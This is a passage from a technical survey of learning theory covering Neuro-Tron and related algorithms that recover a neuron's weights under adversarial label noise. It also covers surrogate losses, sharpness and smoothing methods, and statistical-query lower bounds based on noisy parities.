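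In the three-pixel example with independent standard Gaussian pixels and M = Ā, the matrix has eigenvalues ¾ and ¼. The error in w₁ + w₂ therefore shrinks three times as fast as the error in w₁ − w₂. The method fails if Ā is zero. For example, if the input is a single number x and the two "patches" are x and −x, a ReLU network computes ½|wx|. This function is the same for the filters w and −w, so no algorithm could tell them apart.

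Soltanolkotabi's first step alone would also find w\* with enough data, but its error shrinks only as one over the square root of the sample size. Neuro-Tron multiplies x by the residual. With clean labels, the residual goes to zero as w approaches w\*, so the sampling error does too.

Goel and colleagues allow label noise that averages to zero at every input. Corruption adds the term s·M·E[ξ(x)·x] to the expected update, where ξ = 0 when the adversary doesn't act. This term is zero under their assumption, but an adversary can make it nonzero.

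### The theorem

Karmakar and colleagues assume symmetric inputs whose length has finite moments up to the fourth. Their guarantee depends on three quantities:

- λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of ĀΣMᵀ and measures how strongly correct labels pull w towards w\*. It must be positive.
- λ₂ is the largest factor by which M stretches a vector.
- β₁ = E[β(x)·‖x‖] measures how often the adversary attacks, with more weight on longer inputs.

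When the labels are correct (θ = 0), Neuro-Tron with a suitable step size brings w within ε of w\* with probability at least 1 − δ, for any accuracy ε and failure probability δ. This takes on the order of log(‖w₁ − w\*‖²/(ε²δ)) steps, where w₁ is the starting point.

**Corrupted labels (θ > 0).** Define

c = (1 + α)λ₁/(β₁λ₂) − 1

and suppose that c is positive. Neuro-Tron then reaches accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every θ below the limit θ\* given by

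θ\*² = ε²·δ·c.

The guaranteed accuracy is therefore never better than θ/√(δc). This limit gets worse with larger shifts, more frequent attacks or a smaller permitted failure probability. Larger batches speed up convergence but don't improve the limit. The closer ε is to the limit, the smaller the steps have to be.

To see where the formula comes from, let D be the expected squared distance to w\*. For small steps, and per unit of step size:

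1. Correct labels reduce D at a rate of at least (1 + α)λ₁·D.
2. The adversary increases D at a rate of at most 2θλ₂β₁·√D.
3. Since 2θ√D is at most θ² + D, the adversary's contribution is at most λ₂β₁·(θ² + D). Correct labels win whenever D exceeds θ²/c, so D falls to about θ²/c or less.
4. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the squared distance exceeds ε² is at most D/ε², which is at most δ once D ≤ ε²δ.

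### One Gaussian neuron in 100 dimensions

For a single ReLU neuron with standard Gaussian inputs, M equal to the identity and a constant attack probability β, both λ₁ and λ₂ are 1. The average input length in 100 dimensions is about 9.97, so

c = 1/(9.97·β) − 1.

If the adversary attacks 5% of the labels, c is about 1.0. If w\* also has length 1, θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of about 0.32. Once β exceeds about 0.1, c is negative and the theorem no longer applies.

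This cutoff depends on the units in which one measures the inputs. If you multiply every input by a and divide w\* by a, the labels stay the same, but c + 1 grows by a factor of a. Applying the theorem in the best units and converting back gives a guaranteed accuracy of

2θ·β·E‖x‖/√δ

for every β. The paper describes its guarantee as holding for any probability of attack, and with this change of units it does. However, at θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 the guarantee exceeds 1 once β is above about 0.16. A neuron with all weights at zero is already within distance 1 of w\*.

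The true effect of an attack is much smaller. Suppose the adversary attacks every label with ξ = θ·sign(u·x), where u is a direction of length 1. The expected update is zero where (w\* − w)/2 + E[ξ·x] = 0, which gives

w − w\* = 2θ·√(2/π)·u,

a displacement of about 1.6θ in any dimension. No attack with shifts of at most θ can move this point further, because E[ξ·(u·x)] is largest when ξ always has the same sign as u·x. If the adversary can attack only a constant share β of the labels, the largest displacement is 1.6βθ. The table compares this with the guarantees for θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1.

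| Attack probability β | Theorem as stated | Theorem in the best units | Largest displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0016 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.008 |
| 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | none | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| 1 | none | 6.3 | 0.16 |

At β = 0.05, the guarantee is about 40 times the largest displacement. Markov's inequality accounts for a factor of about 3. The remaining factor of 12.5 comes from the second step of the proof, which bounds the inner product of an input and the current error w − w\* by the product of their lengths. In 100 dimensions, a Gaussian input has length about 10, but its component along any one direction has an average size of 0.8. The theorem's dependence on dimension therefore comes from this bound, not from the attack.

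The adversary can do more damage if β(x) depends on the input. Suppose it always attacks the 5% of inputs with the largest |u·x|, and only those. The displacement is then 0.23θ, three times what a constant β = 0.05 allows, although c falls only from 1.0 to 0.96.

### What omitting the derivative costs

Under the sign attack, Neuro-Tron ends up about twice as far from w\* as ordinary gradient descent, whose displacement is 0.80θ when u is perpendicular to w\*. Near w\*, correct labels push the weights toward w\* equally strongly in both methods. But gradient descent doesn't use the half of the inputs on which the neuron is off, so corrupting their labels has no effect. Neuro-Tron does use those inputs, which helps it escape bad starting points but also lets their wrong labels shift its weights.

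Other attacks affect gradient descent more than they affect Neuro-Tron. If the adversary adds θ to every label, the effect on Neuro-Tron averages to zero because the inputs are symmetric, so E[θ·x] = 0. Gradient descent again moves by about 0.80θ, this time along w\*, because it averages only over inputs on one side.

### How close to optimal the guarantee is

Karmakar and colleagues argue that their trade-off is nearly optimal when the adversary attacks every label. Their example is the relabelling attack described earlier. It moves a single neuron's recovered weights by θ/r when inputs have length at most r, so no algorithm that recovers the filter from clean data can guarantee an error below θ/r. Ignoring the factor 1/δ, the squared error in the theorem is larger than (θ/r)² by a factor of r²/c, which the paper treats as a constant.

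That constant is large in high dimensions. For a ReLU neuron with M equal to the identity and β = 1, c is at most r/d − 1, so r²/c is at least 4d². The guaranteed error is therefore at least 2d times the error that the attack shows is unavoidable, or 200 times in 100 dimensions. The argument establishes that the error must grow in proportion to θ, but not how it should depend on the dimension or on β. Karmakar and colleagues list the dependence on the attack probability as an open question.

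They also propose increasing the network's outer weights as a defence. Multiplying them by q² multiplies c + 1 by q², so the theorem allows more frequent or larger attacks. This helps if the teacher's outer weights are larger too, because the true labels are then larger while the shifts are still at most θ. If the labels are fixed, a student with larger outer weights has to learn a proportionally smaller filter, and its relative error doesn't improve.

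The theorem also gives a condition under which the trained network's mean squared prediction error is at most θ\*². For a Gaussian neuron in 100 dimensions with δ = 0.1, the condition allows the adversary to attack only about one label in 10,000. This is again stricter than necessary, because to first order the largest displacement gives a mean squared error of about 1.3β²θ², which is below θ² for any β up to about 0.88.

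### Rules that don't need symmetry

For a single neuron, other rules work without symmetric inputs. In *Provable Training of a ReLU Gate with an Iterative Non-Gradient Algorithm* (Karmakar and Mukherjee, 2020), the learner uses only examples whose label exceeds θ. A shift of at most θ can't raise a zero label above θ, so the true neuron must be on for these examples. Their correct labels therefore equal w\*·x, and the learner can run ordinary linear regression on them.

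The guarantee has the same form as Neuro-Tron's, but the proof includes a free constant, so the guarantee applies at any attack probability. With the best constant, the accuracy in the Gaussian example at β = 0.05 is about 0.19 instead of 0.32. But the learner has to know θ, and enough inputs must satisfy w\*·x > 2θ. With θ = 1 and ‖w\*‖ = 1, only about 2% of Gaussian inputs do.

Karmakar and Mukherjee also analyse GLM-Tron, which passes repeatedly over a fixed training set. For one neuron, omitting the derivative works for any inputs of length at most 1, because the ReLU never decreases: σ(w\*·x) − σ(w·x) never has the opposite sign to (w\* − w)·x. The adversary may see the whole training set and shift every label by up to θ. After a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, the mean squared difference between the learned and true neurons on the training inputs is below

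ε + θ² + 4θ‖w\*‖.

This bound is weak. With θ = 0.1 and ‖w\*‖ = 1, it is at least 0.41, but a neuron that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of only 0.005 if the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in 100 dimensions.

### Experiments with a mild attack

Karmakar and colleagues compared Neuro-Tron with SGD on networks with 10 neurons and a filter of 25 weights. The inputs had 50 or 100 dimensions and came from two Gaussian distributions, a Laplace distribution or a Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. In one series of experiments, the adversary attacked half the labels, with θ between 0 and 4. In the other, θ was 0.25 and the attack probability ranged from 0.5% to 90%.

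Without an attack, Neuro-Tron recovered the filter to within about 10⁻¹⁴. Its error grew with both θ and β, but it converged faster than SGD and to a smaller error. This was true even for the t-distribution, which the theorem doesn't cover because the distribution's fourth moment is infinite.

These experiments don't test a strong adversary. Each label was shifted by +θ or −θ depending on the example's position in its batch, which is unrelated to the input. Such errors average to zero and don't move the point where Neuro-Tron's expected update vanishes. The remaining error comes from random fluctuations, which smaller steps would reduce. The sign attack would have been a harder test, and by the calculation above, SGD would do better than Neuro-Tron under it for a single Gaussian neuron. Karmakar and colleagues also didn't check whether their set-ups satisfied the theorem's conditions.

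Karmakar and Mukherjee tested their rule on one neuron in 500 dimensions, using the same alternating shifts. The rule's error curves looked very similar to those of SGD, so they suggested that SGD might have a similar guarantee.

### Where the method stops

Neuro-Tron depends on having a single filter. With two independent filters, the expected update would still be linear in the weights, but symmetry would remove the information needed to recover each filter. For example, for ReLU neurons with outer weights of 1, E[y·x] depends only on the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. Recovering the weights of a general two-layer network requires higher moments or the derivative that Neuro-Tron leaves out.

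Real inputs are often asymmetric as well. For instance, pixel brightness is never negative. Subtracting the average brightness makes the mean zero but doesn't make x and −x equally likely. It also changes the network unless each neuron has a bias.

For deeper networks, Karmakar and colleagues suggest building on Wang and colleagues' analysis of very wide networks. They leave open what happens when the adversary corrupts inputs or distorts labels in ways other than adding a bounded shift. The population calculation for one Gaussian neuron doesn't require a bound on each shift. If only the root-mean-square size ρ of the shifts is limited, so the adversary can make a few large errors, the largest displacement is 2ρ, again in any dimension.

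## One neuron under arbitrary label noise

Neuro-Tron's guarantee holds when a teacher network produced the labels and the adversary shifted each one by at most θ. For a single neuron, theorists have proved guarantees that hold for arbitrary labels. Such labels may have no true weights to recover, so from here on w\* means the weights that best fit the corrupted data, and OPT means their squared error. If an adversary changes a neuron's labels by a root-mean-square amount ρ, OPT is at most ρ².

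Between 2020 and 2025, the guarantee for efficient training improved from an error of order √OPT for the ReLU to C·OPT for almost any nondecreasing activation. All of these results need assumptions about the inputs because, under a well-studied complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm achieves a constant factor for every input distribution (Diakonikolas, 2022, *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise*). Efficient algorithms appear unable to achieve a factor of exactly 1 even for Gaussian inputs.

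### From √OPT to a constant factor

At OPT = 0.01, the best neuron's predictions have a typical error of 0.1. Ignoring constants, a guarantee of √OPT allows a typical error of 0.32, and a guarantee of 3·OPT allows 0.17. A neuron that always outputs zero has a typical error of about 0.71 if the inputs are Gaussian and w\* has length 1.

*Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2020) analyses ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from zero and reusing a fixed training set. It proves that the error is at most C·OPT + ε for activations with a positive slope everywhere, such as the leaky ReLU, but only that it is of order √OPT for the ReLU.

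The difference comes from one step of the proof. As in the earlier analysis of one neuron, part of the gradient pulls w towards w\*, and the label errors can push it away. Let q be the typical size of (w − w\*)·x, the difference between the two neurons' weighted sums. If the slope is positive everywhere, the pull is at least a constant times q², and the push is at most a constant times √OPT·q. The pull is therefore larger until q falls to order √OPT, at which point the squared error is of order OPT.

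For the ReLU, the bound on the pull uses the difference between the two outputs, which can be much smaller than the difference between the weighted sums. If w·x = 0.1 and w\*·x = −3, the weighted sums differ by 3.1 but the outputs by only 0.1. The push still depends on the weighted sums, and the proof uses only the fact that they differ by at most B, the largest length of an input, because w stays within distance 1 of w\*. The proof therefore guarantees progress only while the squared difference between the outputs exceeds something of order B·√OPT.

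Frei and colleagues didn't know whether the square root was a flaw in their analysis or a real effect of the non-convex loss. For Gaussian inputs, it is a flaw in the analysis. The wedge argument for correct labels removes it by bounding the pull in terms of the squared distance between the weights. With ρ = 0.1, this argument guarantees that gradient descent started within distance 1 of w\* ends within about 0.16 of w\*, which limits the squared error to about 0.045, or 4.5·OPT.

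*Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) proves a constant-factor approximation guarantee for a broad class of input distributions, including log-concave ones. The algorithm runs gradient descent on a regularized squared loss. The paper shows that essentially all stationary points of this nonconvex loss are approximately optimal.

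A constant factor can be too large to be useful. For a leaky ReLU with slope α on the negative side, Frei and colleagues' constant C is 12/α³ + 2, which is 98 for α = 0.5 and about 12,000 for α = 0.1. For the logistic activation, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), C depends on the smallest slope the neuron could meet during training. If inputs have length up to 10, this is the slope at z = 20, about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and C exceeds 10²⁵. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues gave the first efficient constant-factor algorithm for this activation with Gaussian inputs, using about d/ε samples. The √OPT bound for the ReLU has a similar problem, because its constant grows with the dimension even for Gaussian inputs, as Wang and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on sharpness.

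Frei and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches OPT + ε for both kinds of activation when the label errors average to zero at every input, even if their size depends on the input.

### A convex replacement for the squared loss

The squared loss of a single neuron can have a number of bad local minima that grows exponentially with the dimension. A second approach avoids them by minimizing a different function,

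S(w) = E[∫₀^(w·x) (σ(r) − y) dr],

which Auer, Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1995. It is a surrogate loss, meaning that the algorithm minimizes it in place of the loss that measures success. Its gradient is

∇S(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − y)·x].

This is the gradient of half the squared loss with the factor σ′(w·x) removed. For one neuron, gradient descent on S is therefore the same as GLM-Tron, and as Neuro-Tron with M equal to the identity. The surrogate is convex whenever σ never decreases, because its second derivative in any direction u is E[σ′(w·x)·(u·x)²], which can't be negative.

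In the one-weight example used for Neuro-Tron (inputs of +1 or −1 and a true weight of 1), the surrogate is S(w) = ¼w² − ½w for every w. This is a parabola with its minimum at w = 1, so it has no flat region where training could get stuck.

Now suppose that an adversary lowers the label of x = −1 from 0 to −0.2. A ReLU neuron can't output negative numbers, so w = 1 is still the best fit, with OPT = 0.02. But the surrogate becomes ¼w² − 0.6w, whose minimum is at w = 1.2. The squared error there is 0.04, twice OPT. Gradient descent on the squared loss still ends at w = 1 from any positive start, because the neuron is off at x = −1 and that label doesn't affect the gradient. Gradient descent on the surrogate reaches the minimum from any start, but that minimum can have a larger squared error than the best neuron.

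How much larger is easy to bound when x and −x are equally likely and the inputs have variance 1 in every direction. The lowest point of S is where Neuro-Tron's expected update vanishes, which for a ReLU neuron is at most 2√OPT from w\*. For symmetric inputs, the outputs of two ReLU neurons at that distance differ by a root-mean-square amount of at most √2·√OPT. Adding the error of w\* itself, √OPT, and squaring gives

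squared error at w ≤ (1 + √2)²·OPT ≈ 5.8·OPT.

*Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues, 2020) proved the first efficient constant-factor guarantee for the ReLU with this surrogate. The theorem covers log-concave inputs with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, whether or not they are symmetric. The gradient of S is zero at its minimum w, so E[σ(w·x)·x] = E[y·x]. The entries of these averages are called Chow parameters. The vector of Chow parameters of w\* is within Euclidean distance √OPT of E[y·x], so w and w\* have nearly the same Chow parameters. The proof then shows that, for such inputs, two ReLU neurons with similar Chow parameters have similar weights. An earlier algorithm, based on methods for learning halfspaces, had reached an error of order OPT^(2/3), which is about 0.046 at OPT = 0.01.

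The same paper brings the factor down to 1 + η for any constant η > 0, if the inputs have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, but the algorithm returns a piecewise function instead of a single neuron. It first finds a constant-factor solution w and uses it to divide the inputs into three regions. It outputs zero where w·x is well below zero, fits a linear function where w·x is well above zero, and fits a polynomial of degree on the order of 1/η³ near the boundary. The number of samples grows roughly as d^(1/η³), so for η = 0.5 and d = 100 it is on the order of 100⁸, or 10¹⁶.

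### Sharpness, and where label errors destroy it

Wang and colleagues use the same surrogate in their 2023 paper, but need much weaker assumptions about the inputs. Earlier proofs required tails that shrink at least exponentially and a density that is neither too high nor too low in any low-dimensional projection. This excludes discrete data and data with heavy tails. The new proof needs two conditions:

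- For some positive γ and λ, E[(u·x)²·1{w\*·x ≥ γ‖w\*‖}] is at least λ for every direction u of length 1. In other words, the inputs that clearly activate the best neuron must still vary in every direction.
- In every direction u, the probability that |u·x| exceeds r must fall faster than 1/r⁴.

Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy the first condition with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.31. The condition also holds, with γ = 1 and λ = ½, for discrete inputs whose coordinates are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, if w\* is nonzero only in its first coordinate. The activation σ must be nondecreasing with σ(0) = 0, and its slope must be at most b everywhere and at least a > 0 for positive inputs. The ReLU meets these requirements with a = b = 1.

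Let S̄ be the surrogate with every label replaced by the output of w\*. Wang and colleagues prove that for some μ > 0 and every w of length at most 2‖w\*‖,

∇S̄(w)·(w − w\*) ≥ μ‖w − w\*‖².

They call this property sharpness. Integrating the slope along the line from w\* to w shows that S̄ rises by at least (μ/2)·‖w − w\*‖². Sharpness is weaker than strong convexity because it bounds only the slope along lines through w\* from below, not the curvature everywhere.

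The proof starts from the fact that σ never decreases, so that

∇S̄(w)·(w − w\*) = E[|σ(w·x) − σ(w\*·x)|·|w·x − w\*·x|].

No input contributes a negative amount, so the proof can keep only those with w\*·x ≥ γ (taking ‖w\*‖ = 1).

1. If w·x is also positive, the slope of the activation is at least a between the two values, and the input contributes at least a·((w − w\*)·x)².
2. If w·x is negative or zero, the outputs still differ by at least a·γ. The contribution is then at least a small constant times ((w − w\*)·x)², unless w·x is extremely negative.
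3. The tail condition makes extremely negative values so rare that the proof can ignore them. The first condition guarantees that the remaining inputs vary in every direction, which turns the sum into a multiple of ‖w − w\*‖².

The surrogate improves on the squared loss in the second step, because the squared loss's gradient for a ReLU is zero on inputs with w·x < 0. For Gaussian inputs, the surrogate's μ is exactly ½ at every angle, while the corresponding factor μ(φ) for the squared loss is close to zero when w points the wrong way.

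The algorithm can't compute S̄, because it doesn't know w\*. It sees the actual labels, which add the usual corruption term to the gradient. If the inputs have variance at most 1 in every direction, this leaves

∇S(w)·(w − w\*) ≥ μ‖w − w\*‖² − √OPT·‖w − w\*‖.

When w is at least 2√OPT/μ from w\*, the second term is at most half of the first, so S is still sharp with half the constant. Closer to w\*, the label errors can cancel or reverse the slope. In the one-weight example, the left-hand side is ½(w − 1.2)(w − 1), which is negative only between 1 and 1.2. Training that starts in that interval moves away from the best weight.

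But every w in the region where sharpness can fail already has a small error. If the slope of σ is at most 1, two neurons whose weights are 2√OPT/μ apart have outputs with a root-mean-square difference of at most 2√OPT/μ, so the squared error of w is at most (1 + 2/μ)²·OPT. For Gaussian inputs this is 25·OPT. The algorithm therefore only has to get close enough to w\* for the gradient to become unreliable. It doesn't need to find the minimum of S, which might not be the best neuron.

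Wang and colleagues first cap all labels at a fixed size, so that a few enormous ones can't dominate a batch. The cap is high enough to add at most ε to the error of w\*. They then start at w = 0 and take steps along the surrogate gradient, using a fresh batch of examples each time. The number of steps grows only as log(1/ε). When the tails are light, the batch size doesn't have to grow as 1/ε, because the sampling error of the gradient shrinks along with OPT + ‖w − w\*‖² as w approaches w\*.

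The table compares the sample sizes for the ReLU, without constants and logarithms.

| Result | Inputs | Error | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues, 2020 | bounded, spread out | order √OPT + ε | 1/ε⁴ |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020 | log-concave | C·OPT + ε | d/ε² |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2022 | log-concave | C·OPT + ε | d |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | exponential tails | C·OPT + ε | d |
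| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | tails of order 1/r^k, k > 4 | C·OPT + ε | d/ε^(2/(k−4)) |

The first row has no explicit d, but its hidden constant depends on the length of the inputs. In the last row, heavier tails require many more samples. With d = 100 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 3,000 samples for k = 8 and 100 million for k = 5.

The theorem's constant C is also much larger than necessary. For Gaussian inputs with γ = 0.5, the sharpness proof gives a μ of roughly 0.01 instead of ½. Since C grows as 1/μ², the guaranteed factor is thousands of times too large.

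Sharpness also helps when the data distribution shifts and the labels are corrupted. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the neuron on the worst reweighting of the data, with a penalty of strength ν on reweightings far from the original distribution. If ν is large enough, the worst reweighting multiplies the weight of each example by 1 + (e − ē)/(2ν), where e is its squared error and ē is the average squared error. Suppose 1% of examples have a squared error of 1, the rest fit exactly, and ν = 1. The reweighting then raises the share of bad examples to about 1.5%, which increases the average error proportionally.

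The algorithm alternates between reweighting the examples and moving w along the surrogate gradient. With about d/ε² samples, it brings the squared distance from w to w\* below C·OPT + ε. Here w\* is now the best neuron for the worst reweighting, and OPT is its error under that reweighting. The activation must also be convex.

### Gradients that point the wrong way

The 2023 guarantee depends on the ratio b/a, where b is the activation's largest slope and a is its smallest slope for positive inputs. If the activation levels off, a is zero and the error bound becomes infinite. The problem goes beyond the proof, because for some nondecreasing activations, label errors can turn both the squared-loss gradient and the surrogate gradient away from w\* while w is still far from it.

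Zarifis, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation*, explain this for Gaussian inputs. They treat the length of w\* as known, since one can try a grid of possible lengths, and keep both w and w\* at length 1. Only the angle φ between them matters. Both methods move w in the direction

E[(y − σ(w·x))·h(w·x)·x],

after removing the part along w itself. For the squared loss, h is the slope σ′ of the activation (up to a constant factor), and for the surrogate it is 1. The component of this direction along w\* is at least

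sin²φ·E[σ′(w\*·x)·h(w·x)] − sin φ·√OPT·√E[h(w·x)²].

The first term is the signal from the outputs of w\*. The second is the most that label errors can subtract from it, and for any given w an adversary can choose errors that subtract this much.

One example is an activation that rises from 0 to 1 on a steep ramp of width δ around zero and is flat elsewhere. With the squared loss, only inputs on the ramp affect the weights. The signal is weak because few of these inputs also lie on the ramp for w\*, and the adversary can put all the errors on inputs that do affect the weights. At angles φ much larger than δ, the signal is about 0.16·sin φ and the noise can reach sin φ·√(0.4·OPT/δ). If δ is less than about 16·OPT (0.16 when OPT is 1%), the noise can be larger than the signal at every such angle.

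The surrogate does better here because it uses every input. Its signal is 0.4·sin²φ and the noise can reach √OPT·sin φ, so training makes progress until sin φ is about 2.5·√OPT. For a steep ramp, the two neurons disagree on a fraction φ/π of inputs (φ in radians). At that point, this fraction is about 0.8·√OPT, so the guarantee is again of order √OPT.

Zarifis and colleagues choose h to make the signal as large as possible compared with the noise. If the learner knows only that w·x = z, then w\*·x is a Gaussian with mean z·cos φ and standard deviation sin φ. The best h(z) is the average slope of the activation over this distribution,

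h(z) = E[σ′(z·cos φ + g·sin φ)], with g a standard Gaussian.

This is the slope of a smoothed activation. When w is far from w\*, the smoothing is strong, so inputs some way off the ramp also affect the weights. As w gets closer, the smoothing weakens and the updates depend more on inputs near the ramp. For an almost vertical ramp, the table gives the largest angle at which label errors can still cancel the signal, and the share of inputs on which the two neurons disagree at that angle.

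| Update | OPT = 1% | OPT = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | no progress guaranteed | no progress guaranteed |
| Surrogate | 14.5°, 8% of inputs | 1.4°, 0.8% of inputs |
| Smoothed activation | 5.1°, 2.8% of inputs | 0.05°, 0.028% of inputs |

With smoothing, the disagreement stays at about 2.8·OPT however small OPT is.

The learner can smooth the activation by adding noise to the data. It replaces each input x by cos τ·x + sin τ·z, where z is a new standard Gaussian vector, and keeps the label. Ideally τ would equal φ, but the learner doesn't know φ, so it has to adjust τ during training. The proof shows by induction that τ stays close enough to φ for every step to reduce the angle.

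The induction must start with φ at most of order 1/√log(1/ε), but a random direction in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w\*. Zarifis and colleagues find a better starting direction by choosing a threshold t and recording only whether each label is at least t. Since σ never decreases, the outputs of w\* are at least t on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to w\*. Finding that boundary is a halfspace problem with adversarial label noise, and existing constant-factor algorithms solve it well enough to start the induction.

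For any activation that never decreases and has slope at most b, the final error is at most C·OPT + ε, where C is a universal constant independent of b, the dimension d, and the maximum length W of the weight vector. The algorithm needs about d·(bW)²/ε + d/ε² samples. The result extends to activations with jumps, including halfspaces, if E|σ(z)|^(2+ζ) is bounded for some ζ > 0 when z is Gaussian. Zarifis and colleagues prove that some such condition is necessary even with correct labels.

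### When the activation is unknown

So far the learner has known σ. In a single-index model, the labels still depend on x mainly through one weighted sum, but the learner must find both the weights and the activation. OPT is now the smallest error over all allowed weights and activations. An obvious method alternates between fitting the best non-decreasing curve to the labels as a function of w·x and taking a gradient step with that curve in place of σ.

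Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, explain why this is hard to combine with smoothing. The smoothed gradient uses the activation's slope, and a fitted curve can be close to σ while its slope is quite different, especially when w is still wrong and the labels are corrupted. Nobody has shown that the resulting gradient points towards w\*.

They avoid the problem by estimating a direction straight from the data, without using the gradient of any loss. For each value z, consider the vector

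g(z) = E[y·x_⊥ | w·x = z],

where x_⊥ is the part of the input perpendicular to w. If the labels are exactly the outputs of w\*, all these vectors lie along one line. That line has the direction v, the part of w\* perpendicular to w, scaled to length 1. For Gaussian inputs,

g(z) = sin φ·h(z)·v,

where h is the same smoothed slope as before. The learner doesn't need to know h to find the line. It forms the matrix M = E[g(z)·g(z)ᵀ], averaged over z, and computes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. With correct labels this eigenvector is v, up to sign, and turning w towards v brings it closer to w\*.

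Label errors also add to g(z), but only by a limited amount. For a unit vector u perpendicular to w, let m(u) be the root-mean-square size of g(z)·u, which equals √(uᵀMu). With correct labels, m(v) is sin φ times the root-mean-square size of h, and m(u) is zero for every u perpendicular to v. By Cauchy–Schwarz, errors with mean square OPT change m(u) by at most √OPT. So if m(v) is more than 2√OPT with correct labels, it remains larger than m(u) for every u perpendicular to v when the errors are included. When the activation is known, smoothing works as long as m(v) with correct labels exceeds √OPT, so in this comparison, not knowing the activation only doubles the threshold.

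The learner also has to estimate M from a finite sample. One way is to average the labels of inputs with similar values of w·x, since exactly the same value almost never appears twice.

The algorithm returns both a weight vector and an activation, with a squared error of at most C·OPT + ε, where C is again a universal constant. The number of samples it needs is d² times a polynomial in 1/ε, W and the largest slope L. When the activation is known, the number is proportional to d. The theorem also covers activations with jumps, under the same condition as before. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier efficient algorithm for unknown activations allowed any inputs with bounded second moments, but its error was of order W·√OPT. Another achieved an error within a constant factor of OPT, but only for activations whose slope stays above some a > 0 for positive inputs.

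Both 2025 algorithms require Gaussian inputs, a stronger assumption than the margin and tail conditions that are enough for the ReLU. Wang and colleagues describe halfspaces as a major obstacle to extending these results beyond Gaussian inputs. Finding an efficient constant-factor algorithm for a broader class of inputs remains an open problem when the halfspace's boundary need not pass through the origin, even though the activation is known.

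## What no efficient algorithm can do, and what remains possible for several neurons

Some of the guarantees so far are weak only because of how they were proved. For example, gradient descent on a ReLU neuron does better than the √OPT bound when the inputs are Gaussian. But if some widely held conjectures are true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error of OPT + ε, even for a single ReLU neuron.

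The obstacle is computation, not lack of data. If the labels are bounded, on the order of d/ε² examples are enough for the neuron that best fits the sample to have error close to OPT on new data. Trying every weight vector on a fine grid could find this neuron, but in 100 dimensions, a grid with only ten values per weight has 10¹⁰⁰ points. The question is whether a much faster search can do as well.

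### Algorithms that see only averages

Most of the known limits concern statistical-query (SQ) algorithms, which work from estimated averages instead of individual examples. At each step, such an algorithm picks a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives a number within τ of the average E[q(x, y)]. It can use earlier answers to choose q. The tolerance τ corresponds to a sample size, because estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples.

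Many algorithms fit this description. Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis (2020), in *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs*, list spectral methods, moment and tensor methods, and local search. They add that every algorithm then known to have a non-trivial guarantee for learning a halfspace or ReLU neuron under arbitrary label noise either is an SQ algorithm or can easily be converted into one.

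Gradient descent on the expected loss also fits, provided that each gradient only has to be accurate to within τ. For a ReLU neuron, the squared-loss gradient from earlier splits into two averages:

E[σ(w·x)·1{w·x > 0}·x] − E[y·1{w·x > 0}·x].

The first average doesn't involve the labels, and the second is a correlation between the label and a function of the input. Algorithms that use only these two kinds of average are called correlational, and they are weaker than general SQ algorithms when labels are real numbers. When labels are ±1, the two classes are equally powerful, because any q(x, y) is then a function of x plus y times another function of x.

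Training on large fresh batches behaves almost the same way, since each batch average is close to its expectation. Online SGD with one example per step is outside the model, and Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans (2019), in *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals*, note that the standard result on simulating gradient methods with statistical queries excludes it. Repeated passes over a fixed training set can also use more than correlations. After one step from zero, the weights contain a multiple of yᵢxᵢ, so whether the neuron is active at xᵢ in the next step depends partly on yᵢ.

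### Hiding a parity from a neuron

The 2019 paper shows that a fast algorithm for finding the best ReLU neuron would also solve learning sparse parities with noise, a problem most theorists consider hard. Each input in that problem is a list of d random signs, and the label is the product of k of them, with a fraction η of the labels flipped at random. The task is to find which k signs are in the product.

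Partial guesses don't help, because any k − 1 of the relevant signs give no information about the product. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, there are 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of relevant signs. According to Goel and colleagues, the best known algorithm takes about d^(0.8k) steps.

1. Multiply each sign by the absolute value of a fresh Gaussian number. The inputs are now standard Gaussian, and their signs still determine the product. Replace each label of −1 by 0.
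2. For each coordinate j, delete that coordinate from every input and run the ReLU learner on what is left.
3. If j is one of the k relevant coordinates, the remaining inputs contain no information about the label. No ReLU neuron can then have a squared error below ½ − 1/(4π), about 0.420.
4. If j is irrelevant, a neuron with equal weights on the k relevant coordinates does slightly better than that. Measuring the learned neuron's error on separate examples therefore shows whether j matters.

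The reduction needs a very accurate learner because the advantage in the last step is small. Without flipped labels, the advantage is about 0.066 for k = 2, 0.0019 for k = 6 and 0.00015 for k = 10. Goel and colleagues prove that it shrinks at most exponentially in k, so an accuracy of ε is enough to find parities with k of order log(1/ε). If finding them takes time d^(Ω(k)), where the exponent is at least a constant times k, then learning a ReLU neuron to error OPT + ε takes time d^(Ω(log(1/ε))). An earlier paper, *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (2016), also linked ReLU neurons to noisy parities, but for inputs of zeros and ones.

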